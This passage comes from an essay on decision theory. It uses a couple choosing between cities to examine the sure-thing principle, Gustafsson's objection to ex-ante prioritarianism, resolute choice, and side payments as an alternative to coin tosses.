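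Thoma has the same worry about Bradley and Stefánsson's view. She thinks that if chances have value of their own, instrumental rationality alone cannot even require an agent to value a larger chance of something good more than a smaller one.

The couple can give a reason for valuing fairness, beyond saying that it does. Most people can see why Bob should have a chance of getting the city he wants, and it is hard to think of a comparable reason for taking a sure loss. But this is a moral argument about what deserves weight, and the couple cannot win it by pointing out that it is acting on its own preferences.

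### A cost that nobody collects

Giving up independence also makes decisions harder. The philosopher R. A. Briggs raised this objection in 2015 against risk-weighted expected utility theory, the theory behind Reu's dislike of tossing a coin. The objection concerns the sure-thing principle, a version of independence that does not need given probabilities. Under this principle, an agent that prefers one option to another supposing that an event happens, and also supposing that it does not, should prefer that option without knowing whether the event happens. An agent that satisfies the principle can split a problem into separate events, decide what to do in each, and combine the answers.

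Buchak, who developed the theory, summarises the objection as saying that her agents lose a valuable tool for simplifying decisions. She denies that this shows they are irrational, but grants that such criticisms point to some drawbacks of the theory.

Alice and Bob also can't plan for each outcome of a coin toss separately. Suppose they have agreed to abide by a toss between Atlanta and Boston, and are looking at flats in Atlanta. One flat gives them the utilities used so far, 0.92 for Alice and 0.12 for Bob. Another is nearer Bob's work and gives 0.72 and 0.16. If they were certain to move to Atlanta, they would take the second flat, because it scores 0.339 and the first scores 0.332. But with the toss, they would take the first, because the whole plan scores 0.510 with the first flat and 0.466 with the second. They can't choose a flat in Atlanta without considering how each of them would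 do in Boston, so they can't leave the choice to a friend who knows only about Atlanta.

Comparing plans is quick with one coin and two flats. But if Alice and Bob face ten such choices, each of which arises only if a different event occurs, they may have to compare 1,024 plans, while an agent that satisfies the sure-thing principle makes only ten comparisons. A resolute couple avoids the exploiter's fees partly by doing this extra work. If they decide each branch separately instead, they will accept the exploiter's swaps again.

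### When both members expect less

The lock in Atlanta helped Bob at Alice's expense, so one could always describe the couple's loss as somebody's gain. Gustafsson's 2021 paper describes a series of choices, with no exploiter and no fee, that leaves everyone expecting less.

He argues against prioritarianism, the view that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. In ex-ante prioritarianism, one takes each person's expected well-being, applies a function that rises ever more slowly, and adds up the results. If the function is the logarithm, this gives the same ranking as the geometric score with equal weights, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

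Gustafsson's two people are also called Alice and Bob. Suppose a coin lands, and they then choose between an equal result, worth 0.50 to each, and an unequal one. The unequal result gives Alice 0.90 and Bob 0.25 after heads, and the reverse after tails. The equal result scores 0.500 and the unequal one 0.474, so a couple that accepts separability chooses equality whichever way the coin lands. The table shows what the couple could have expected before the toss.

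| After heads | After tails | Alice expects | Bob expects | Score before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Unequal | Equal | 0.700 | 0.375 | 0.512 |
| Equal | Unequal | 0.375 | 0.700 | 0.512 |
| Unequal | Unequal | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.575 |

The couple follows the first plan, which has the lowest score of the four. Alice and Bob would each expect 0.075 more from the last plan. Foresight does not help, because the couple makes only one choice, after the coin has landed. If someone offered before the toss to bind them to the unequal results, they would both want to pay for it, whereas Alice on her own would have refused the lock in Atlanta.

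The example does not depend on the logarithm. In Gustafsson's general version, the equal result gives each person 1, and the unequal one gives the lucky person 1 + δ + ε and the unlucky person 1 − δ. For any function that, like the logarithm, rises more slowly at higher levels, some positive δ and ε make the unlucky person's loss of δ outweigh the lucky person's gain of δ + ε. The couple then chooses equality, and each person expects 1 when each could have expected 1 + ε/2.

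A resolute couple would follow the last plan. Gustafsson objects that the couple has to judge its choices from some particular moment, and that the start of a decision tree is an arbitrary one. Each agent could instead judge from the first choice they ever faced. But if Alice makes the choice after heads and Bob the one after tails, and neither has faced a choice before, they both choose equality and both have lower expected well-being. Judging from the beginning of time avoids this, but many people might never have existed, so it is doubtful that they had any expected well-being then.

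This objection is more troubling for a general theory of distribution than for a couple, who can judge from the moment they made their agreement. Gustafsson's other objection is harder for the couple to dismiss. After the coin lands heads, nothing is uncertain, and the resolute plan gives Alice 0.90 and Bob 0.25 when they could have had 0.50 each. Yet the reason to adopt such a score was concern for whoever is doing worse. Alice can remind Bob that he accepted this risk for an equal chance of 0.90. That reply is fair if 0.25 means a small flat, but poor if it means going hungry.

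The couple cannot avoid losses simply by giving up its preference for mixtures. If it scored each result first and then averaged over the coin, as an expected utility maximiser would, it would value a toss between the two unequal results at 0.474. It would then reject the toss in favour of 0.50 each, although both members expect 0.575 from the toss. It would make this mistake in a single choice. Gustafsson accordingly treats the problem as one for prioritarianism in general. The couple could avoid the problem by adding up the two utilities, but it would then choose the unequal result every time, and in the original example it would send Bob to Atlanta without a toss.

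### Compensation instead of a coin

One critic who replied to Garrabrant doubted that a couple can have preferences. In his view, Alice and Bob each have preferences, but together they have only a rule for making decisions. Such a rule may be sensible even if it is inefficient, for instance because it is simple or gives people no incentive to lie. He objected that calling the rule a preference makes its defects look like a new kind of rationality. Citing Harsanyi's theorem, he argued that only a weighted sum of the members' utilities deserves to be called a group's preferences. Garrabrant asked in return whether Bob can have preferences and, if so, why the couple can't.

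What counts as a loss depends on the answer. If the couple has only a rule, a fall in its score harms nobody, and only losses to its members count. Alice and Bob still each lose 0.025 on average if the couple is myopic, and both also expect less if it always chooses equality. But the choice between the locked toss and Atlanta is then only a conflict between them, in which one gains and the other loses.

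The critic also argued that Alice and Bob could do better with a side payment. In the California case, suppose the job falls through and they can transfer utility to each other without loss. Atlanta gives Alice 0.60 and Bob 0.10, while Boston gives them 0.20 and 0.60. If they go to Boston and Bob transfers 0.45 to Alice, she has 0.65 and he has 0.15, so both are better off than in Atlanta. They could agree to this before they hear about the job. Their plan to fall back on Atlanta would then leave both worse off than they could have been, whether or not an exploiter turned up.

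A side payment can also beat the original coin toss. If the couple chooses Atlanta and Alice pays Bob 0.40, each has 0.52, slightly more than the 0.51 each expects from the toss. Because this arrangement needs no coin toss, nobody can sell them a second toss or a lock.

Garrabrant agrees that if the couple could transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum of their utilities and settle the difference with a payment. But he assumes that efficient compensation is impossible, and says he made the decision a big one for that reason.

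How inefficient the payment has to be depends on the case. In the California example, Bob gains 0.50 from Boston and Alice loses 0.40, so both can come out ahead if more than 80 per cent of what he gives up reaches her. In the original example, Alice can pay at most 0.41 before she would rather have the toss, and Bob needs at least 0.39, so the coin becomes worth tossing if less than about 95 per cent of the payment arrives.

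Alice and Bob must have money they both value to pay the exploiter's fees, but this doesn't show that they can compensate each other. If they share a bank account, they can pay an outsider from it but not each other, because anything Alice gives Bob is already half his.
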